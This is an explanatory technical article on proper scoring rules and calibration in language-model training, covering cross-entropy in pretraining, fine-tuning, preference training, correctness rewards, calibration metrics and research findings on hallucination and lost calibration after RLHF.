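# Proper scoring rules as training losses and rewards for language models

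## Scoring rules, calibration and the stages of language-model training

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability after the outcome is known. For example, if a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, the formula computes a grade from that probability and whether it rains. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best average grade by reporting the probability they believe. A meteorologist devised the first such rule in 1950 to stop weather forecasters from gaming their evaluations.

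The same mathematics applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. They generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training repeatedly grades the model's output and adjusts the model to improve its grades. Some common grading methods are proper scoring rules, but others are not and do nothing to push the model's probabilities toward the truth.

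### What makes a rule proper

Write $p$ for the probability the forecaster believes, $q$ for the one she reports, and $y$ for the outcome, 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A scoring rule $S(q,y)$ can be a loss, where lower is better, or a reward, where higher is better. The literature uses both, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn their readers, and a change of sign turns one into the other. Take $S$ as a loss. Before the weather arrives, the forecaster can only work with the loss she expects by her own lights:

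$$L(q,p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

The rule is proper if $L(p,p) \le L(q,p)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no other report beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. (Under a merely proper rule, some dishonest reports may tie.)

Three strictly proper rules turn up constantly. Written as losses, they are:

- the log score, $-\log q$ if it rains and $-\log(1-q)$ if it does not;
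- the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$;
- the spherical score, $-q/\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$ if it rains and $-(1-q)/\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$ if it does not.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line of algebra. The expected loss is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the report at all. The first is zero at $q=p$ and positive everywhere else.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the full derivation for the log score. For a belief $p$ and a report $q$, the expected loss $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$ has the derivative $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$. For $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this is zero only where $q=p$. The second derivative, $p/q^2 + (1-p)/(1-q)^2$, is positive throughout, so that point is the minimum. The spherical score can be understood geometrically. Up to sign, its expected loss is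 the projection of the belief $(p, 1-p)$ onto the direction of the report $(q, 1-q)$, and the projection is longest when the two point the same way.

Here are the expected losses for a forecaster who believes 0.7, with a fourth rule, absolute error $|q-y|$, for comparison.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | −0.73 | 0.34 |
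| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | −0.70 | 0.30 |

Under the first three rules, exaggerating worsens her expected score by an amount that depends on the rule. A Brier loss can never exceed 1, but the log loss is infinite if she reports certainty and the event doesn't happen, and she believes there is a 30% chance that it won't.

Absolute error, unlike squared error, can reward a forecaster for misreporting her belief. If she believes the probability of rain is $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives 0.30, so she does best by announcing that it will definitely rain. This happens because her expected loss from reporting $q$, $p + q(1-2p)$, is linear in $q$. The best report is therefore 0 or 1, unless $p$ is exactly one half, when all reports have the same expected loss. The same problem affects any reward that is linear in the report, such as one equal to the probability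 she gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, acknowledge the "intuitive appeal" of that linear score but show that it is improper.

Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, but taking the square root of a single Brier loss gives absolute error, which is not proper. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward other researchers proposed in 2026 for training language models is based on an absolute difference and is not proper either.

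The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a reward of 1 if the outcome the forecaster reported as more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 if she reports 0.7, but also if she reports 0.51 or 0.99. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but any report on the same side of one half does equally well.

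### Where the theory came from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters under evaluation were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. To address this, he proposed scoring forecasts by squared error. He summed the error over both classes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the figures in the table. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

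Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) then applied the idea to educational testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, they sought test scores that a student could maximise if and only if she reported her honest degree of belief in each answer. They gave a method for generating a "virtually inexhaustible" number of such scores for questions with two possible answers. They also treated the case where the student has to supply the answer herself. Tan and colleagues regard this case as the closest precursor of the rewards that now combine a language model's correctness with its confidence.

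There are so many proper rules because there are so many convex curves. L. J. Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities contains the representation that now bears his name, and Gneiting and Raftery, whose report the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published in 2007, made it rigorous and general. In the two-outcome case, and with scores written as rewards, draw any strictly convex curve $G$ over the interval from 0 to 1 and set

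$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

A forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ then expects a score of $G(q) + (p-q)\,G'(q)$. This is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve $G$ at $q$. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so her expected score is highest when she reports $q=p$, and it then equals $G(p)$. The curve $G(p) = -p(1-p)$ gives the Brier score, and $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives the log score.

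### Calibration and discrimination

A language model is usually asked to forecast whether its own answer is right. It answers a question and gives a confidence, and a grader later marks the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. If a model gets 60% of a set of questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use those confidences to decide which answers to check. Weather forecasters have long known this problem from the climatological forecast, which gives the historical frequency of rain every day of the year. Brier examined ten real forecasts from a period when it rained three times. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his doubled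 scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19.

What the constant forecast lacks is discrimination, the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. A proper score charges for both failings, and Waghmare and Ziegel give the general split of an expected loss into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the inherent uncertainty of the questions. For the Brier score, let $r_q$ be the share of right answers among those with confidence $q$, and $a$ the overall accuracy. Then

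$$\mathbb{E}(q-y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(q-r_q)^2 \;-\; \mathbb{E}(r_q-a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

Three imaginary models give the same answers to 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A always reports 0.6. Model B reports 0.9 on fifty questions, where it gets 45 right, and 0.3 on the other fifty, where it gets 15 right. Model C splits the questions into the same two groups but reports 1.0 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

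| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The last two columns hold the measures that papers on language models report most often. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ answers:

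$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidences give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so C matches B despite being very overconfident.

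ECE does not distinguish A from B, and AUROC does not distinguish B from C. Mucsányi and colleagues stress the first weakness, pointing out that ECE is not a proper scoring rule and that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can reduce ECE to zero by reporting that accuracy as the confidence in every answer. ECE also changes with the number of bins. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful, and a paper that reports it without AUROC or a Brier score leaves open the more useful question of whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

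A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence, a distinction that ECE does not record. Brier published an early version as a table of 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters had given rain a probability of 0.8 or more, it rained half the time. The diagram can mislead unless it comes with the number of answers in each bin, since a large gap may be based on only two or three cases.

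### The stages of training

A modern language model usually goes through several kinds of training, and they grade it on different things.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss, called cross-entropy, is the log score. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

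Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log score as the loss but changes the training text. Developers collect a much smaller set of example prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. The score now rewards good forecasts of how the writers of those responses phrase things. If the writers never express doubt, a model that fits their responses well will not express it either.

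Preference training replaces the fixed target with judgments by people, or by models standing in for them, about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to predict these judgments and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without this second model. In both methods, the training signal depends on which responses the judges preferred, and no step compares a probability with an outcome.

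Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, observe that the reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same for an admission of ignorance as for a confident error. Training need not include every stage or follow this order. Damani and colleagues, for example, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

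In pretraining, the text supplies the correct token, so the loss can adjust the probability of every candidate at once. Reinforcement learning has no correct token to use as a target, so it trains the model on its own outputs, usually by a policy gradient. The model samples several outputs for one prompt, say eight, and the reward function grades each. Suppose six are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0. The average reward is 0.75, so each right output is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the right outputs and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to those margins. If all eight outputs earn the same reward, the margins are zero and the model does not change. The update follows the average of $(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{output})$, where $R$ is the reward, $b$ the baseline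 (here, roughly, the group's average) and $\pi$ the probability the model gave to that output. The reward can be any number that a program can compute, but the model learns only about the answers it sampled.

When a model picks one option from a list, its expected correctness reward is the probability it puts on the right option, so the reward is linear in that probability, as in the rain example. Suppose the evidence gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B a probability of 0.3. A model that samples A with probability 0.7 has an expected reward of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, while one that always picks A has an expected reward of 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of picking A toward 1. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among options, notes that such a reward trains the answer but does not train the probability to be accurate.

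*SanSi* subtracts from each reward the probability that the model gave to the option it sampled, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. This makes the average gradient proportional to that of the Brier score. Over three training runs, this version reached an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy. Three runs are few, and the gap in the first is tiny, but they show that a policy gradient can train probabilities from sampled options when the reward is right.

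### Three places to read confidence

A weather forecaster has one probability to report. A language model offers at least three, and they need not agree.

Token probabilities are the numbers a model computes to generate text. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probability of the letter A directly. Longer answers need a convention for combining token probabilities, and Damani and colleagues average those of the tokens inside the answer. Reasoning models complicate this because their reasoning has normally settled on an answer before they write the final one. The last step is then close to copying, so the probability of the answer tokens is high even when the reasoning was shaky.

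Measuring confidence by how often an answer recurs across repeated samples avoids that problem. If a model answers the same question twenty times, reasoning afresh each time, and fourteen runs end in the same answer, the estimated confidence in that answer is 0.7. This requires twenty runs instead of one, and somebody has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

Stated confidence is a probability, such as "70%", that the model writes beside its answer. It takes little compute to produce, and any user can read it. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the token probabilities or how often the model's answers are correct. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the stated confidence, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model wrote 51% or 99%.

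Damani and colleagues compared two of these readings, stated confidence and answer-token probability, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that they had trained with a correctness reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that doubt was often the right response. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had written "100%" beside every answer. The token probabilities were about as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72, so unlike the stated confidence they still gave a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong.

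## Cross-entropy as a log score, and why pretrained models came out calibrated

Pretraining grades a language model one token at a time, and the grades add up to a log score for the whole text. The model's probability for a text $x_1 x_2 \dots x_T$ is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(x_1 \dots x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

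If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its token losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11. They sum to 2.41, the negative logarithm of 0.09, which is the probability the model gives the whole text. So a next-token predictor is also a forecaster of whole texts, scored by a strictly proper rule.

Write $Q$ for the distribution that the texts come from and $P$ for the model's. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, give the standard split of the expected loss, which follows from adding and subtracting $\log Q(x)$:

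$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[-\log P(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[-\log Q(x)]}_{\text{entropy } H(Q)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy is the loss of a perfect forecaster, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the additional loss from a model being wrong about the distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $P = Q$. The rain forecaster who believed 0.7 and reported 0.9 had an expected log loss of 0.76, of which 0.61 was entropy and 0.15 was divergence.

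Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so we can't tell from a model's loss how far it is above the minimum. But the entropy doesn't depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the expected loss lowers the divergence by the same amount. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies the identity to supervised fine-tuning as well as pretraining. It also adds a key condition: matching the training data gives well-calibrated confidence when those data are representative of the task.

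### Why the log score, and what happened with the others

The Brier score would be awkward for grading a whole text. When outcome $i$ occurs, the Brier loss is $1 - 2p_i + \sum_j p_j^2$, where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that sum would have about $10^{45}$ terms for a text of ten tokens. The log score uses only the probability of the text that occurred.

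Statisticians call a rule with this property local. As Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain, the log score is essentially the only rule that is both proper and local, a result they credit to Bernardo in 1979. (With only two outcomes the restriction is empty, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.)

They avoided the problem by applying the Brier and spherical scores to each next-token distribution separately, which requires summing only over the vocabulary. A model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution of whole texts right, so the ideal model is the same as under the log score. On two translation datasets and one summarization dataset, however, models trained from scratch learned fastest and ended up best with the log score, followed by the spherical score and then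 the Brier score.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the log score has a larger gradient early in training, and a short calculation supports them. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. If an untrained model gives 32,000 tokens equal probability, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the correct token's logit is about $-1$, while that of the Brier loss is about $-1/16{,}000$. Common optimizers rescale gradients, so the Brier loss is at less of a disadvantage in practice than this ratio implies. Shao and colleagues' comparison also used training settings that other researchers had chosen for the log score.

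The order reversed when the team took models already trained with the log score and switched to another rule for the last part of training. The table gives their results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). The LLaMA rows show averages over four translation directions after instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

| Model | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
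| Transformer, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Transformer, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

These gains are in translation quality, not calibration. In the English-to-German experiment, the model's log score got much worse as its BLEU improved. One likely reason is that the Brier and spherical scores barely penalize neglecting unlikely tokens. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 labels, where one has a true probability of 0.901 and the others have 0.001 each. A forecaster who puts all the probability on the first label gets an expected Brier reward of 0.802, against 0.812 for an honest forecast. Under the spherical score the difference is 0.9010 against 0.9011, while under the log score the penalty is infinite.

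The same forecast scores best under every strictly proper rule, but the rules can rank two imperfect models differently, and training only produces imperfect models. Consistent with this, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) found that models trained with different proper rules differed in calibration.

Some models have no token probabilities to grade. Shao, Li and colleagues compress four tokens at a time into a vector of real numbers and train a model to generate the next vector. There is no finite list of candidate vectors, and the model can draw samples but can't compute how probable a given vector was, so the log score is unavailable. They use the energy score instead, which *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) had applied to images. As a loss, for a true vector $y$ and independent samples $x, x', x''$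 from the model, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-y\| - \mathbb{E}\|x'-x''\|.$$

The first term penalizes distance from the truth, and the second rewards variety among the samples. Without the second term, a model would score best by always producing one central guess, much as absolute error rewarded the rain forecaster for claiming certainty. The score is strictly proper. Eight samples per step were enough for training.

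To compare this model with ordinary ones, the team needed a measure that also works from samples alone. Two samples $x_1, x_2$ give an unbiased estimate of the Brier score if you count one point for each sample that matches the real text and subtract one if the samples match each other. In ordinary models, where the team could compute both, the resulting measure had a correlation of −0.97 with cross-entropy. A vector model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72 on it, against 6.05 for an ordinary model with 281 million, and took 44% less computation to train. The saving came from handling four tokens per step. With one token per vector, the energy-trained model needed more computation than an ordinary model and did worse.

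The most recent result repeats the pattern from translation. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) took pretrained models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors and trained them further with different losses. For the same amount of extra training, the Brier loss produced better text than cross-entropy. The Brier loss remains a way to continue training, and the log score is still the standard loss for pretraining from scratch.

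### The same loss made image classifiers overconfident

A strictly proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Developers usually train image classifiers with cross-entropy, but in 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks were poorly calibrated. Larger networks tended to be worse, and calibration could deteriorate even while accuracy improved. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a proper loss can fail to produce calibration in practice because the model cannot represent the right probabilities or because it overfits.

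Overfitting matters because propriety concerns expected loss over all possible cases, while training lowers the loss on a finite set of examples. A classifier that already labels every training image correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its probabilities for those labels from 0.95 to 0.999. It still makes mistakes on new images, but now with 0.999 confidence. Its loss on new images therefore rises, even though its error rate may stay the same or fall.

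Guo and colleagues' remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer to uniform without changing their order, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting this one number improved many classifiers, which means that training had left an easy reduction in held-out loss unused.

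Language-model developers are less likely to miss such a reduction, because they watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss climbs. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer this explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and credit it to Błasiok and colleagues (2023). It also accounts for why only some image classifiers are well calibrated.

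### Early measurements

The first broad evidence that pretrained language models were calibrated came from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. They labeled the options with letters and read off the probability the model gave each letter. For their largest models, these probabilities tended to match how often each option was right. Calibration depended on the layout of the question and improved when the prompt included a few worked examples.

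Multiple choice is a favourable case because each answer is a single token, so a model with calibrated next-token probabilities also has calibrated answers. When a model is asked for the capital of France in its own words, it may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Cross-entropy scores each wording as a separate text and doesn't add together the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing. It was therefore unclear whether pretraining would also calibrate the total probability a model gives to each meaning.

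### Improvements too easy to miss

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a pretrained model should be calibrated, because a simple adjustment could lower a miscalibrated model's loss. For example, a model might give its top answer a probability of 70%, counting all the ways of wording it, on a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, reduces the top answer's probability to 0.60 and the expected loss by 0.023 per question.

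The general calculation is short. Let $c$ be the probability on the favourite answer and $a$ the share of the time that it is right. Multiplying that answer's probability by $s$ changes the expected loss by

$$\Delta(s) = \log(1 - c + cs) - a \log s.$$

At $s = 1$, before any rescaling, the derivative is $c - a$. The loss therefore falls if $s$ is made slightly smaller when confidence exceeds accuracy, or slightly larger when accuracy exceeds confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same derivative to argue that pretraining should calibrate a model, because a miscalibrated model that can represent the rescaling is not at a local minimum of its loss.

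Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into an equivalence theorem by letting the multiplier depend on confidence, so that a model might scale down its favourite answers at 70% confidence and scale them up at 30%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its favourite answers if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected loss, a condition called local loss-optimality. This holds for any model, any distribution of questions and any rule for grouping answers, by meaning or otherwise. An approximate version also holds, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments can lower its expected loss only slightly.

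The theorem doesn't show that real training reaches such a point. To argue that it does, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is much weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model. Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result in 2024, but the assumption itself remains unproven. It also limits the conclusion to the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, because calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would require far more adjustments than the model could learn from a realistic amount of data.

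Whether an adjustment is easy depends on how the model writes. It can't rescale finished answers, only the probability of each next token. To carry out the adjustment, it has to multiply the probability of each candidate token by

$$1 + (s-1)\,g$$

and renormalize, where $g$ is the chance that the response will end in the favourite answer if that token comes next. In the example, "Paris" settles the matter ($g=1$) and loses probability, while "Lyon" rules Paris out ($g=0$) and gains some. "It's" leaves the chance at 0.7, and after renormalizing its probability is unchanged.

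So the model must be able to estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need to identify the correct one. The estimate is easy when the question is the capital of France, but when a problem takes ten steps of arithmetic, a model may be unable to predict what number it will reach.

### What 650 evaluations found

This condition leads to predictions that Nakkiran and colleagues tested in over 650 evaluations. They used models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where necessary. They measured the model's confidence as the share of responses in the largest group, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

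Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all cases. Whether they replied in a word or a full sentence made little difference, as expected if calibration depends on an answer's meaning rather than its phrasing. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they were less accurate. Earlier multiple-choice studies had found that calibration improved with size, so the two ways of measuring confidence give different results on the effect of size. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration after preference training, and many preference-trained models were overconfident.

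Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, made base models underconfident on mathematics, so they were no longer calibrated. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only modestly ahead of the others. If 30 of 50 responses give the right answer and the rest are split among many others, confidence is 60%, although the most common answer may be right nearly every time.

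The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately, so the difficulty comes from the reasoning rather than the mathematics. Reasoning helps because it lets a model reach answers it couldn't have produced immediately, which is also why the model can't predict its answer distribution before it starts reasoning.

The team also tested the condition directly by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on predicted, from the question alone, the distribution of answers its model would give. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This correlation, across 15 combinations of model and response style, supports the theory. But the poor results came almost entirely from the chain-of-thought cases, so the test doesn't rule out other explanations of how reasoning affects confidence.

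### Calibrated to text, not to truth

Here, "right" means agreeing with the training text. If 80% of the relevant passages in a corpus repeat a popular misconception, the loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.8. On trivia and school mathematics, the written answers are mostly correct, so calibration to the text looks like calibration to fact. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only questions whose answers follow the same distribution as the training text. They note that TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, doesn't meet this condition, so poor calibration there would be consistent with the theory.

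Text without a single error wouldn't solve the problem, as Kalai and colleagues show. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possibilities, and the training text contains $N$ statements, each giving either the correct answer or an admission of ignorance. Let $sr$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by $N$. Then, with probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

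$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training distribution produce the responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. With a million statements, this lower bound drops to about 8% because the third term is much larger.

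Facts seen once matter, even though a model could memorize them, because they indicate how many facts it never saw. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate. If 20% of a sample consists of items that appear once, then about 20% of further draws will be new items. No training method can beat guessing on a birthday that never appeared. The capitals of countries appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound sets almost no minimum error rate.

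The bound compares the model's error rate when generating responses with its error rate when classifying them as valid or invalid. The classification test is half valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and half random errors. A response is accepted as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that the generation error rate is at least about twice the classification error rate. Part of the reason is that the model generates each accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$, while that error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The rest comes from calibration. A calibrated model gives the rejected responses the same total probability as the training distribution does. If some of them are valid, only a little of that probability can fall on the valid ones, so the rest falls on errors.

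A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but it would have a large $\delta$ because the training text usually gives a date. The bound applies to base models because pretraining calibrates them to their text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that no longer hallucinates should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

This is consistent with the good calibration results for base models. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 0.3% and is right 0.3% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The user can't see this low confidence in a single response, which is a date written as fluently as any other.

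### Long passages drift

The evaluations of answers involved short responses or a single final result. For longer passages, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average log loss on human text with its entropy, the average of $-\log P$ over text that it generates itself. If the model matched the human distribution exactly, the two would be equal. Generated text tends to be incoherent when entropy is above the loss and repetitive when it is below.

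They measured the loss on human text and the entropy of generated text in four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. The loss stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of a passage. The entropy climbed, as Braverman and colleagues had reported in 2020. In training, a model always predicts the next token of a human-written passage. When it generates, it continues from its own output, and one strange token makes the next more likely to be strange. For a model with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the true distribution, the gap at step $t$ can be as large as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound grows from 0.11 at the first step to 1.01 at the hundredth.

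Larger models were hardly better calibrated on ordinary prose. In the newer families, the calibration error on Wikipedia and stories fell roughly as model size to the power −0.13, and in the older ones it barely fell. Code improved faster, with an exponent of about −0.35 in the newer families. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare words and ideas. Human prose has so many of them that a larger training set keeps adding new ones that the model sees only once, and the model may go wrong after producing one of these. Their simplified theory predicts an exponent of −0.10 for the stories, which means that cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

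Developers keep long outputs coherent by instruction tuning or by sampling at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. In these experiments, both methods lowered the entropy and raised the log loss on human text, so the models became more coherent by covering less of what people write.

In principle, raising the probability of each whole text to a suitable power and renormalizing would correct the entropy without increasing the loss, but this requires a sum over every possible text. Pretraining can therefore fail to make this kind of improvement even if it has made every easy one. Cao and colleagues prove that a more manageable procedure exists, which adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy would follow it. The procedure assumes that accurate predictors of that future entropy can be trained, and it is still impractical because it needs a separate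 predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

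## The loss of calibration in preference training, found in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes reliability diagrams for GPT-4 before and after post-training. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and plot the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A, B, C and D against how often that option was right. After pretraining, the points lay close to the diagonal and the ECE was 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

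Post-training changed the model's probabilities but left its accuracy about the same. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average.

OpenAI withheld the details of its training method and did not break the result down by training stage. We therefore can't tell from the plot whether supervised fine-tuning or RLHF caused the loss of calibration, and later researchers disagreed about this.

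### Which step does the damage

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the loss of calibration to instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They started from LLaMA-7B, an open base model, and measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning made calibration worse on all three while accuracy stayed roughly the same, and RLHF did little further harm to calibration.

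Supervised fine-tuning uses the log score, a strictly proper rule, but the log score calibrates a model only to its training data, and only if the model doesn't overfit. One of the datasets, Alpaca, consists of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated. A model that fits those responses well is good at predicting what the OpenAI model would write, but its probabilities may not match how often an MMLU answer is right.

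Two other findings by Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation. Synthetic data did more harm than human-written data. Parameter-efficient tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, limited the harm, as one would expect if overfitting were part of the problem.

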